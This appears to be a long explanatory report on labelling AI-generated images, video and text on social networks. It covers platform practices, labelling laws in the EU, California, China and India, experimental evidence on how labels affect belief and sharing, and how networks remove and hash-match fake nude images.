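Networks also put AI labels on real pictures. In May 2024 Meta began labelling posts "Made with AI", relying partly on metadata, and photographers soon found the label on their own work. PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes ‘Made with AI’ Label to ‘AI Info’ After Widespread Backlash* (2024) explains that many Photoshop tools triggered the label even when AI had not touched 99% of the image. Meta's software presumably read the metadata correctly, but it was a mistake to use the same label for a wholly generated picture and a photo with a small blemish removed.

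In *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, published by Partnership on AI, Meta acknowledges that minor edits triggered the label, which surprised many creators. The company changed the wording to "AI info" that July. In September it announced that it would make the label less prominent on real photos edited with AI, as PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024) reported. The newer wording is less accusatory but also less informative. EMARKETER's *Instagram’s optional AI creator tags offer voluntary disclosure amid detection gaps* quotes the accompanying text as "Content in this post may have been modified with AI", which could describe either a fabricated war scene or a retouched wedding photo.

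Classifiers can wrongly flag an unusual real picture as AI-generated. YPulse's *Creators are stressed about incorrect AI content labels* (2026) reports that TikTok, Instagram and YouTube were still mislabelling the work of people who pride themselves on not using AI. Nobody outside the companies seems to know how often this happens.

Even an accurate classifier can produce many wrong labels when most uploads are real. Suppose, for illustration, that a classifier catches 80% of AI-generated images and mislabels 1% of real ones. If 10% of a million uploaded images are AI-generated, it labels 80,000 images correctly and 9,000 wrongly. If only 1% are AI-generated, it labels 8,000 correctly and 9,900 wrongly, so most of its labels are mistakes. A network can protect photographers from wrong labels by requiring a higher classifier score before it labels an image, but it will then miss more AI-generated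 images.

People whose work is wrongly labelled need a way to object. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* found that only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, had an appeal process for this. YouTube now lets creators change a label that its classifier applied, but not one applied because the video was made with YouTube's own AI tools or has C2PA metadata showing that it was entirely AI-generated. This distinction is reasonable because the classifier's result is weaker evidence, but it lets a dishonest creator who has stripped the metadata try to remove a correct label.

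### Where viewers see the label

Viewers may miss a label that is poorly placed. In 2026, YouTube moved its label for realistic AI content from the description to just below the player for long videos and onto the picture for Shorts. For animated, unrealistic or slightly altered videos, the label still appears only in the description.

Rijsbosch and colleagues found that viewers could see every label on TikTok and X without clicking, compared with 82% of labels on YouTube and 60% on Instagram. Instagram's good score in the upload test also includes less visible labels. Six of its 14 labels apparently appeared only in the post's description, and without them its labelling rate would fall from 82% to 47%.

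Few people open a label to learn more. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) covers 29 days in October 2024, when Instagram displayed the "AI info" label more than a trillion times. Users clicked on it or took some other action about 60 million times, or roughly once for every 17,000 displays. Some people no doubt read the label without clicking, but Meta counted a view whenever the label loaded, so the display count doesn't show how many people noticed it.

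### Reducing the reach of AI content

In 2026 several networks went beyond labelling and began to limit how widely they recommend some AI content. Instagram was already acting against individual posts. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that 9.31% of Instagram's entries in an EU database of moderation decisions between January 2025 and September 2026 concerned synthetic media, and that Instagram had removed or demoted nearly all of these posts. The database can't be used to count labels.

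On 2 December 2026 Instagram announced that it would stop recommending realistic AI-generated images, video and audio that lack a label. *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels* (Sunnetci, 2026) reports that creators will be notified when a post is no longer recommended and can restore it by adding a label or winning an appeal. Cartoons and minor edits are exempt. Instagram has also begun to warn people before they publish a file that contains AI signals. *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the rules also apply to Facebook, and that accounts that repeatedly break them will no longer be recommended to new users.

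Instagram says that a label will not itself reduce a post's reach, so an honest creator has little to lose by adding one. But the threat deters only people who expect the network to catch them. Someone who strips the metadata and evades the classifier keeps their audience and still appears authentic. Mistakes will also do more harm, because a photographer whose real picture is wrongly flagged as AI-generated could lose viewers until a review succeeds. Instagram concedes that its systems "may not always get this right", and Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, warns that wider enforcement could bring more false positives.

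Instagram had already applied a similar rule to whole accounts. MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label* reports that profiles built around an AI-generated person must carry a label or Instagram will stop recommending them. Creators who use AI tools but appear as themselves don't need the label.

Other networks have focused more on the volume of low-effort AI content than on whether its origin is concealed. Compare the Cloud's *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports that Snapchat stopped recommending wholly AI-generated videos in its Spotlight feed on 2 August, and that LinkedIn introduced a button for reporting "AI slop" and classifiers that reduce the reach of such posts. In January, YouTube reportedly closed 16 channels with a combined 35 million subscribers under its policy on inauthentic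 content, but it says an AI label alone affects neither recommendations nor earnings.

In July, TikTok promised to test better detection of accounts that post AI-generated spam about politics, current events, money or medicine (ChannelX, *TikTok expands AI literacy initiatives and joins C2PA Steering Committee*, 2026). It is also testing a setting that lets users choose how much AI content they see.

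## Laws that require platforms to label AI-generated content

Social networks in Europe and the United States began labelling AI-generated posts mostly under their own policies. Governments have since started to require labels, but they disagree about who should add them. The EU gives most of the responsibility to AI companies and to professionals who use AI. California will soon require large platforms to show viewers any data a file carries about its origin. China and India demand the most of platforms, which must also look for unmarked AI content.

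Most of the deepfakes that Rijsbosch and colleagues found in ordinary posts had no AI label, and a law that applies only to marked files may do little about them.

### Duties on the makers of AI systems

A platform can read a mark only if someone has added one, so all these governments also regulate AI companies. Under Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, companies that provide image, video, audio or text generators must mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated. The rule has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. Older systems had until 2 December, when an EU ban on nudify tools also took effect (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

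Light editing is exempt from marking. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list cropping, red-eye removal and noise reduction as examples. Under the guidelines, an edit needs a mark if it replaces a face or inserts a person in a way that changes a picture's meaning. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 50 means.

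The Commission also published a code of practice on 10 June 2026. It has one section for AI companies and another for the professionals who use their tools, according to the law firm Reed Smith. PPC Land (2026) reports that a single marking technique is not enough under the code for most content, which makes sense because metadata is easily lost. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission expects companies that don't sign to compare their own measures with the code's and explain how they comply, and says they may get more requests for information. Regulators can reduce a fine for a company that has followed the code.

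Open-weight models are harder to cover. Article 50 applies to open-source AI systems, but the Commission does not regard a model on its own as a system. A developer who publishes only the weights therefore has no duty to mark what people make with them, although the Commission encourages developers to build marking into the model. A company that turns those weights into an app must mark the app's output. When someone runs the weights at home, there may be no company with that duty.

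California has had a similar law since 2 August 2026. Its AI Transparency Act, which the legislature passed in 2024 as SB 942, requires AI companies to put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio. The disclosure must include the company's name, the AI system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. Companies must also give the public a free tool for reading it. The penalty is $5,000 a day for each violation.

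A bill to revise the act, SB 1000, was still pending that August. CalMatters (2026) records that it became law on 30 September, with immediate effect. The main changes, which Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) sets out, are these:

- The act used to cover only AI systems with more than a million monthly users. It now covers any generator that is publicly accessible in California, apart from some exemptions such as a temporary one for assistive technology.
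- The hidden disclosure must comply with widely recognised industry standards or work alongside them.
- AI companies no longer have to offer users a visible label.
- A company can send people to another organisation's verification tool instead of building its own.

The last change lets companies without a public detector of their own comply by linking to a suitable tool that reads their marks. Indicator and WITNESS found in August that many companies had no public detector.

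Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the bill, wanted the change on standards because platforms will be required to read only data that follows industry standards. Without the change, he argues in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), AI companies could comply by using marks that no platform would read. The change may be smaller than this suggests, because Mayer Brown's *New Obligations Under the California AI Transparency Act and Companion Chatbot Law* (2025) lists consistency with industry standards among the older version's requirements.

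Dropping the visible label requirement was more controversial. Becker worried that visible labels imply that everything without one is authentic. TechNet, a technology industry group, called mandatory visible labelling unfeasible. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy objected to the change, arguing that a visible label is the easiest way for people to learn where content came from. Without the requirement, California depends largely on platforms to show viewers that information.

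China requires AI companies to add both a visible label and hidden metadata. A user can ask for a copy without the visible label, but the company must first make the user responsible for labelling it and then keep a record for at least six months. India requires services that create realistic synthetic media to label it prominently and, where technically feasible, to embed permanent metadata. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires businesses that offer generative AI to disclose that their output is AI-generated. It does not place this duty on social networks that only carry other people's files.

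### Professional users in the EU

Article 50(4) of the AI Act covers "deployers", meaning people and organisations that use AI professionally. Since 2 August 2026 they have had to tell viewers when an image, video or recording is a deepfake. They must also label AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has properly reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. Deployers face the same maximum fines as AI companies.

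The EU AI Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. The European Commission interprets "existing" broadly. A realistic depiction of an invented person can count because such a person could plausibly exist, but a depiction of an elephant driving a car does not. Deepfakes in obvious satire and fiction still need a disclosure, though it can be discreet enough not to spoil the work.

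Viewers must be able to notice the label when they first see the content. A notice hidden under layers of menus, for example, is not enough, according to the Commission. Professionals may use a very large platform's own labelling tool, but only if the resulting label is clear. Instagram sometimes puts the label only in the post's description, so an advertiser who uses its labelling tool correctly might still have an inadequate label.

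Private individuals are exempt from Article 50 when they use AI for purely personal purposes. The Commission's examples include people who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media. Anyone who regularly earns money this way counts as a professional, so the exemption wouldn't cover most full-time influencers. It would probably cover a teenager, but not against criminal law, which applies to illegal images whether or not they carry an AI label.

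### What platforms must do

The table compares the rules for platforms that carry other people's content.

| Law | Platforms covered | What triggers action | What viewers should see | In force | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: Digital Services Act, Article 35(1)(k) | More than 45 million monthly EU users | A systemic risk, such as election disinformation | A prominent marking, if the platform chooses this measure | Since August 2023 for the first platforms | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
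| California: AB 853 | More than 2 million monthly users | Standard-compliant origin data in the file | Whether origin data exists and what made the file | From 1 January 2027 | $5,000 per violation per day |
| China: labelling measures | Services that spread online content | Metadata, a user's declaration or signs of AI | A label for confirmed, possible or suspected AI content | Since 1 September 2025 | Penalties under existing internet laws |
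| India: amended IT rules | Social media with at least 5 million registered users in India | A user's declaration or the platform's own check | A prominent label | Since 20 February 2026 | Possible loss of immunity for users' posts |

### The EU's general duty on very large platforms

A network that only carries other people's content is not a deployer under the AI Act. The European Commission "strongly encourages" such networks to keep the marks that AI companies add and to help viewers recognise AI content, but Article 50 provides no fine for a network that removes the marks. A network does have duties under the article when it acts in another role, such as having to mark the output of an image generator it offers.

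The strictest duties in the Digital Services Act (DSA) apply to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. These platforms must assess the systemic risks of their services, including risks to elections and public debate, and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. One possible measure, listed in Article 35(1)(k), is to mark realistic fakes prominently and give users an easy way to flag them.

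This provision is broader than Article 50 because it covers fakes made with any technology, including ordinary editing software. It also covers deepfakes made by private persons, since it applies to what the platform displays, whoever made it. But labelling is only one item in a list of measures, so a platform could argue that it deals with the risk in another way, such as by recommending suspicious videos less. The Commission would probably have to show that the platform's measures were inadequate as a whole before fining it, and a single unlabelled video would be weak evidence of that. Smaller platforms don't have this duty.

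The EU's AI Act and DSA are meant to support each other. AI companies add marks under the AI Act, and very large platforms can use these marks to find AI content and reduce the risks that the DSA makes them manage. The main weakness is that Article 50 of the AI Act does not require platforms to read the marks.

### California's duty to pass on origin data

California will soon require platforms to check content for marks that identify it as AI-generated. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, AB 853, on 13 October 2025. It applies to social networks, file-sharing services and search engines, and to messaging services that let a user reach more than 100 people at once. AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025) gives the full text.

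From 1 January 2027, a large platform must check the files it distributes for provenance data that complies with a widely adopted standard. The law doesn't name C2PA, but that standard presumably qualifies. If the data reliably shows that an AI system made or substantially altered the file, or that a camera captured it, the platform must make this clear to users. It must name the AI system or camera where applicable and say whether there is a digital signature. Users must also be able to inspect the data on the platform, through a link, or by downloading a copy of the file that retains the data.

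The platform must not knowingly strip this data if keeping it is technically feasible. This may be the biggest change for networks, many of which still discard it. They could continue to remove sensitive details such as a photographer's location, because the ban covers only digital signatures and data that can't reasonably identify a particular user.

An earlier draft of the law, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), was stricter. It required a conspicuous label for any machine-readable provenance data, banned stripping that data outright, and also covered web browsers and advertising networks. The final law limits the duty to standard-compliant data and adds the words "knowingly" and "to the extent technically feasible". A platform that converts every upload to its own format might argue that keeping the data isn't feasible, but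 that would be hard to maintain if a competitor had managed to keep it.

SB 1000 did not amend the section on platform duties. It may still help platforms, because more AI companies now have to add marks in a format that platforms can read.

The size of the penalty depends on what counts as a violation. The law treats each day of non-compliance as a separate violation, at $5,000. If a court treated a platform's failure to build the required display as one continuing violation, a full year would cost:

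365 × $5,000 = $1.825 million

A fine of $5,000 a day is small for a company like Meta, but if the court counted every affected post separately, 1,000 posts would cost $5 million a day. The law's text doesn't settle which reading is right. Only the state's attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel can sue, so someone harmed by a fake would have to persuade one of them to act.

California has also tried to regulate deepfakes more directly. A 2024 law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove or label certain election deepfakes during the four months before a vote, but legal challenges blocked it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. AB 853 may be easier to defend because it only requires platforms to pass on technical data, not to judge whether a post is deceptive.

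This approach also depends on accurate data. The committee warns that someone can feed a real photo into an AI generator and get it back almost unchanged but with an AI watermark. A platform that relied on the watermark would then label a real photo as AI-generated. California hopes to reduce confusion by having real pictures marked too. Cameras and phones first produced for sale in the state from 2028 must embed origin data in their pictures by default. Most cameras already in use will continue to take unmarked pictures for years.

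### Looking for unmarked content in China and India

China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* require platforms to label content according to the evidence that AI made it. If a file's metadata shows that it is AI-generated, the platform must tell viewers so. If there is no such metadata but the uploader declares that AI was used, the platform must say that the content may be AI-generated. If there is neither, but the platform finds a visible AI label or other signs of AI generation, it must label the content as suspected of being AI-generated.

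In each case, the platform also writes its finding into the file's metadata, along with its own name or code. Another platform that receives the file can read that record unless someone has removed it.

The graded wording handles uncertain detection honestly by showing viewers how strong the evidence is. But a "suspected" label may still harm a photographer whose picture is real, and such mistakes could outnumber correct labels when AI images are rare.

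China also requires app stores to ask developers who submit an app whether it generates content with AI and, if so, to check their labelling materials. This is one of the few labelling duties anywhere that begins before an app has any users. It probably works better with established developers than with those who conceal what their app does, because the store relies on what developers tell it.

India's February 2026 amendments require large social media platforms to ask users whether their content is synthetic before displaying it. The platforms must then check the answer using suitable technical measures, which can include automated tools. If either the user's declaration or the check shows that the content is synthetic, the platform must label it prominently. The rules cover realistic pictures, video and sound but exclude routine editing. The government dropped a draft requirement that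 the label cover at least 10% of the picture.

The rules treat a platform as careless if it knowingly allows unlabelled synthetic content or fails to act on it. The platform can then lose its legal immunity from liability for its users' posts, which could cost far more than a fixed fine. This risk also gives platforms a reason to label anything doubtful, because wrongly labelling a real video carries less legal risk than failing to label a fake.

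Both countries' rules depend on detectors that work poorly on edited or recompressed files. A legal duty can make a company look for AI content and spend more on detection, but the company may still be unable to detect it.

### The same unmarked deepfake in each jurisdiction

Suppose that in mid-January 2027 someone at home uses an open-weight model to make a realistic video of a mayor taking a bribe. The file has no metadata or watermark. The person posts it to a very large social network for their own amusement and doesn't mention AI. The network's classifier rates it as probably AI-generated.

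In the EU, the uploader has no duty to label the video, because the use is purely personal. The model's developer published only weights, so it probably had no duty to mark the output either. The DSA requires the network to manage risks to public debate, and labelling the video would be a sensible way to do so, but no rule specifically requires a label on this post.

In California, the network finds no standard-compliant provenance data, so AB 853 does not require it to disclose anything, whatever the classifier's result. The law might still apply to the model's developer, since SB 1000 removed the user threshold, but a duty to add hidden marks is hard to enforce when users can switch the marking off.

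In China, the network must label the video as suspected AI content because it has found signs of AI generation. The uploader has also broken the rules by not declaring the AI content when posting it. In India, the uploader must tell the network whether the video is AI-generated, and falsely says it is not. The network must then check that answer and add a label if it accepts the classifier's result as confirmation. South Korea's AI Basic Act does not require either the uploader or the network to label the video.

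Different facts would change these results. If a political consultant made the video for a paying client in the EU, the consultant would have to label it or risk a fine. If the classifier missed the video, the video would probably go unlabelled in China and India too. The Indian network could then defend itself by showing that it had made a reasonable attempt to check.

If the video came from a commercial generator and still had its C2PA manifest, the Californian network would have to disclose that AI made it and name the generator. The Chinese network would change its label from suspected to confirmed if it could read the manifest. The Indian network would have much better evidence that the uploader had lied. In the EU, the generator's maker would have met its obligations under Article 50, but the network could still choose whether to show a label. If the uploader recorded the video from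 a screen before posting it, the manifest would be lost and the Californian network would again have nothing to disclose.

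## Whether labels change what people believe and share

A label has to affect people in several ways before it prevents deception. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, describe an AI-generated picture of an explosion near the Pentagon that caused a dip in the stock market. If the picture had carried a label, investors would still have had to notice the label, accept that AI made the picture, doubt that there had been an explosion and decide not to share the post. Researchers have measured all four outcomes, and a label can change one without changing the next.

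Most of the evidence comes from online experiments in which participants see mocked-up posts, some with a label, and then answer questions. Because the researchers assign the labels at random, they can be fairly confident that a label caused any difference in the answers. But people probably look more closely at a post in an experiment than in a feed, so the effects on a real network may be smaller.

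### Noticing the label and accepting it

Some people miss a label even when they see only one post. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, placed the label in a small banner below the picture, and some participants said they did not notice it at first.

Others see a label but rely more on what they notice in the video. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, told participants just before a video that it had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake". In three experiments, between 60% and 82% of those who got this warning and then watched a deepfake said they thought it was one. Fewer than half of them mentioned the warning when explaining why. Most pointed to something in the video, such as a visual defect. As generators improve, there will be fewer defects to find,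 and people who rely on them may start to reject correct labels.

A general warning is much less useful than a label on a particular item. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, researchers showed people four real videos and one deepfake, and told them at least one was fake. Only 21.6% chose just the deepfake, while nearly half wrongly chose more than one video.

### Belief in what a picture shows

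Wittenberg and colleagues ran two experiments in late 2023 with a total of 7,579 Americans. Each person saw one post with a picture that journalists or fact-checkers had found to be both AI-generated and misleading. After an unrelated task, participants rated how far they believed the post's claim. Those who had seen any kind of label believed it less, by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in the other. (A standard deviation measures how widely answers vary. If answers follow a bell curve, a fall of 0.25 moves someone from the middle of the range to about the 40th percentile.)

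The wording made some difference. In the first experiment, an "AI-generated" label lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations and a "Manipulated" label by 0.27. A "False" label, which mentioned a review by fact-checkers, lowered it by 0.23, though the difference between "False" and "AI-generated" could be due to chance.

In *Implied Authenticity Effect*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) found a larger effect for the label "AI-generated" among 877 German Instagram users in April 2025. Each participant saw 12 posts, half real and half AI-generated or AI-altered, and rated whether the event in each had taken place. The label lowered these ratings by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, or 0.27 standard deviations. The country, the date and the mix of posts all differed from the American study, so it's hard to say why the effect was larger.

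### Saying how a picture was made or warning that it deceives

Wittenberg and colleagues distinguish process-based labels, such as "AI-generated", which describe how a picture was made, from harm-based labels, such as "misleading", which warn that it could mislead people. Their second experiment tested the two separately and together. A label combining both messages lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations. Each message lowered belief, but neither strengthened the other's effect.

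The German study found practically no difference between its "AI-generated" and "Misleading" labels. However, the small print on the "Misleading" label said that AI had generated the media, so the study compared a label describing how the media was made with one that also called it misleading.

Process labels are far easier to apply on a large scale, because nobody has to judge whether a post is deceptive. The labelling laws in Europe and California also mostly concern how content was made. Process labels work well enough if the aim is only to inform people. Participants in Wittenberg and colleagues' study rated "AI-generated" 0.65 standard deviations higher than "Misleading" for helping them understand how the content was made. But viewers still have to work out for themselves which of the labelled pictures are deceptive.

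In *The paradox of AI content labeling*, Gong, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested clear labels, ambiguous labels and no labels on 760 people in simulations of TikTok and the Chinese video site Bilibili. The ambiguous labels led people to avoid the information. Instagram's statement that a post "may have been modified with AI" may have the same effect, and perhaps China's "suspected" label would too.

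### Arguments written by AI

Labels seem to be least effective against persuasive text. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it and others that a human policy expert had, and did not tell the rest who wrote it. Of those who saw an authorship label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they meant to share it. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* that the messages moved participants' views by almost 10 percentage points on average.

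A photograph is evidence of an event only if a camera was there, so learning that AI made it removes most of its value. But a reader can weigh an argument for paying student-athletes without knowing who wrote it. Consistent with this, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that a label made a text seem less accurate and made people less interested in the policy it described, but did not significantly change their support for the policy. Labels are therefore a weak defence against a campaign that uses AI to write thousands of decent arguments for one side.

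### Deepfakes that still work after a warning

Clark and Lewandowsky made their own deepfakes so nobody could have seen them before. In the first two experiments, a fictional local official, John Carter, appears to have been secretly filmed admitting to a bribe. In the third, a fictional vegan influencer confesses to eating meat. The researchers also filmed real versions in which an actor speaks the same lines. The table gives the share of participants in the second and third experiments who judged the person guilty and cited the video as a reason.

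| Video | No warning | General warning that deepfakes exist | Warning that this video is a deepfake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribe, deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Bribe, real | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Eating meat, deepfake | 87.5% | not tested | 56.0% |
| Eating meat, real | 83.3% | not tested | 78.9% |

The specific warning had a large effect, but about half of viewers still relied on a video they had just heard was fake. For comparison, when noise from a slot machine drowned out the confession, only about 10% found Carter guilty based on the video.

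Between 45% and 54% of the participants who said that the video was a deepfake still used its content to conclude that the person was guilty, so disbelief in the warning doesn't explain the video's influence.

The characters were fictional, and some participants may have treated the confession as part of the story, much as a cinema audience accepts that a character committed a murder. Clark and Lewandowsky can't rule out that this explains the effect. The groups were also small, with 34 to 60 people in each cell of the table. I still expect some of the effect to carry over to real people, because earlier psychological research has found that discredited information can influence people who know it is false.

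### Sharing, likes and views

In both of Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments, the "AI-generated" label had no significant effect on willingness to share, like or comment. The estimated falls in willingness to share were 0.04 and 0.07 standard deviations. This may be because people share posts that are funny or that concern them personally, as well as posts they believe. In the first experiment, labels that didn't mention AI, such as "Manipulated" and "False", did reduce willingness to share.

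The results differed for headlines. In two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain, Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that labelling headlines as AI-generated reduced both their perceived accuracy and people's willingness to share them (*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*).

People who say they would share a post may not do so, so data from real networks are valuable here. Carney, Riveros and Tully (2026) studied behaviour on TikTok after it introduced its disclosure policy, ran eight experiments, and found that disclosing AI use reduced engagement. Science Says' *“Made with AI” gets lower engagement* reports that the TikTok dataset covered 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, and that likes fell by 7 to 8% and comments and shares combined by 7%.

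Viewers felt less connected to a creator who used AI, partly because they thought the creator had made less effort. This explained the fall, which had little to do with deception. The fall was smaller when the disclosure signalled more effort. An anonymous account that posts fake war footage has no such connection with its audience, so the 7% figure may not apply to it.

In *The Impact of AIGC Disclosure Policy on Video Consumption and User Engagement*, Li, Dang and colleagues (2025) compared video categories with a lot of AI content to categories with little, before and after a large video platform introduced a disclosure policy. Plays and likes for AI-generated videos fell overall, but labelled ones got more engagement than unlabelled ones. These results are preliminary, and labelled videos may have got more engagement because creators who label their videos make better ones.

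Neither of these field studies assigned labels at random. Deng and Qian (2026) have registered a randomised trial, *An Economic Experimental Study on the Impact of AI Tags*, that will measure clicks and likes as well as credibility ratings.

For now, creators who disclose their use of AI have some reason to worry. Instagram promises that a label won't in itself reduce a post's reach, but viewers may still like the post less. Late disclosure may be worse. A researcher at Copenhagen Business School suggests that users may feel deceived if they learn only afterwards that a post was entirely AI-generated, which is a risk when viewers have to open a description to find the label.

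### True content that loses trust

People often treat an AI label as a sign that a claim is less likely to be true, although the label only describes how the content was made. In Altay and Gilardi's experiments, labelling headlines as AI-generated lowered their perceived accuracy whether they were true or false, and whether people or AI had written them. According to The Decoder, participants were not more sceptical when told that "AI-generated" meant only that AI had improved the style. They were more sceptical when told that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, or when given no definition. Readers apparently assume the most extensive use of AI unless told otherwise.

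Labelling pictures has the same effect. Höltervennhoff and colleagues showed 1,354 survey participants true and false claims, each with either an AI-generated or a human-made image. Labels reduced belief in false claims with AI-generated images, as intended, but also made people more hesitant about true claims with such images. A charity that illustrates an accurate report with an AI-generated picture might therefore lose credibility by labelling it.

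The Debrief reports that in another experiment, with more than 400 participants, AI labels on science posts reduced trust in correct information and could make misinformation seem more credible. The second finding conflicts with most of the picture experiments and needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

Wrong labels do more direct damage. When Clark and Lewandowsky told people that the real bribe video was a deepfake, the share who found Carter guilty because of it fell from 89.7% to 65.8%. The fall was much smaller for the influencer. A politician caught on camera could exploit this by insisting that a genuine recording is fake, a tactic researchers call the liar's dividend, and a mistaken label from the network would support that false claim.

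### Unlabelled fakes that gain trust

If viewers get used to seeing labels on AI-generated pictures, they may assume that a picture without one is real. This is called the implied authenticity effect. Researchers had already found a similar effect with fact-checks, where warnings on some false headlines made headlines without warnings more believable.

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested for it by labelling only three of the six AI pictures that each participant in their label groups saw. People who had seen a label rated unlabelled pictures 1.9 points higher on the 100-point scale, about a fifth of the size of the label's direct effect. A fifth sounds harmless, but the direct effect applies only to fakes with a label and the side effect applies to all the others. If c is the share of fakes that a network labels, the average change in belief across all fakes is:

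change = −9.1 × c + 1.9 × (1 − c)

The two effects cancel out when c is about 17%. Below that, labelling makes people trust fakes slightly more on average than they would without labels.

The 1.9-point figure is an average across real and fake pictures. For unlabelled fakes alone, the estimate was 1.1 points, which could be due to chance, so the table shows both estimates. The table's coverage rates come from the audits of real networks described earlier.

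| Share of fakes labelled | Change in belief, using 1.9 | Change in belief, using 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 14% (Instagram, March 2026) | +0.4 points | −0.3 points |
| 33% (deepfakes found in ordinary posts) | −1.7 points | −2.3 points |
| 61% (test uploads, September 2026) | −4.8 points | −5.1 points |

On these figures, labelling a third of fakes is still better than labelling none. But the calculation assumes that networks miss deceptive and harmless pictures equally often, and they probably don't, because people who want to deceive have a reason to remove the metadata.

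Suppose that 80 of 100 AI-generated pictures are harmless and 20 are deceptive, and that a network labels 70% of the harmless ones but only 10% of the deceptive ones. It can truthfully report that it labels 58% of AI-generated pictures. Yet belief in the deceptive ones rises by 0.8 points:

−9.1 × 0.1 + 1.9 × 0.9 = +0.8

With the lower estimate of 1.1, the change is less than 0.1 points, so the labels achieve nothing against the pictures that matter most.

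These are small numbers from one experiment, and the side effect might grow or shrink as people get used to labels. It is also partly beneficial, because the increase in trust was clearest for real photographs, at 2.4 points, and people are right to believe those.

Trusting a post because its image has no AI label is a mistake when someone has attached a false claim to a real photograph, such as a picture of an old flood presented as today's. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that labels made people more susceptible to false claims with human-made images. Better AI detection would not fix this, because the network would be right to leave the AI label off.

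Labelling real pictures might make people less likely to trust unlabelled fakes. In the earlier research on headlines, adding a "Verified" label to some true headlines removed the undeserved trust in unlabelled ones. California will require new cameras to embed origin data from 2028, which could eventually allow similar labels on photographs, although a "taken with a camera" label would not reveal a false caption either.

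### Why a label does little for the victim of a fake nude

When labels help, they do so by making viewers doubt that something happened. That does little for a girl whose classmates are sharing a fake nude of her. They may well already know it's fake, but it still shows her face on a naked body without her consent, and she still has to sit in class with people who have seen it.

Researchers don't seem to have tested labels on fake nudes, and it would be hard to do so ethically with pictures of real people. The nearest evidence is research, described by PsyPost, on deepfake videos of politicians. Fact-checks made people less likely to believe the videos were real but did not repair the damage to the politicians' reputations. The bad feeling had largely faded by the end of the week, once participants were away from the videos. Students don't get that break at school, because the image and the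 jokes about it can keep circulating.

A label could help a victim show that she never posed for a fake picture of her, and data in the file might help the police trace the tool that made it. But many fakes from altered open-weight models carry no such data. A label is also unlikely to stop the picture spreading, because someone who sends it to humiliate her doesn't need anyone to think it is real. The network has to take the picture down to reduce the number of people who see it.

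## Removing AI-generated sexual images from social networks

Social networks usually take down a fake nude only after somebody reports it. They can block copies of known pictures, but that doesn't catch newly made fakes. Until May 2026, no US federal law required a network to act on such a report if the person in the picture was an adult.

### From a report to a removal

The person in the picture first has to find out that the image exists, which she may never do if people share it in private groups or disappearing messages. She then has to find the right form. In May 2026 Indicator looked for one on 16 platforms and found a way to report fake nudes on all except Apple's App Store. Some forms were hard to find. Bluesky's was under "Adult content" and required users to log in, so a victim without an account could not use it.

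Next, the network has to consider who is complaining and whether she consented. Moderators can't see consent in a picture, and X allows consensual adult nudity, so nudity alone isn't enough reason for X to remove an image. *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) says that X's form for reporting these images required a name, an email address, a signature and official ID in 2024. US law now requires less from the complainant and doesn't mention ID. In practice, a network has little evidence except the complainant's word.

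If the network accepts the report, it deletes the post and may suspend the account. It then has to deal with copies.

### How networks find copies

Networks use hashing to look for copies of a picture. Hashing turns the picture into a short digital fingerprint. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. Networks therefore tend to use perceptual hashes, which change only slightly when the picture changes slightly. A simple one shrinks the picture to a small greyscale grid and records whether each square is brighter than the next.

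Suppose a fingerprint has 256 bits and the network treats two pictures as a match if they differ in 31 bits or fewer. A resized copy might differ from the original in 10 bits. Two unrelated pictures would differ in about 128, because each bit has an even chance of matching. Heavy cropping or editing can make a copy differ from the original in more than 31 bits, so the network would miss it. The network could raise the limit, but it would then block more unrelated pictures.

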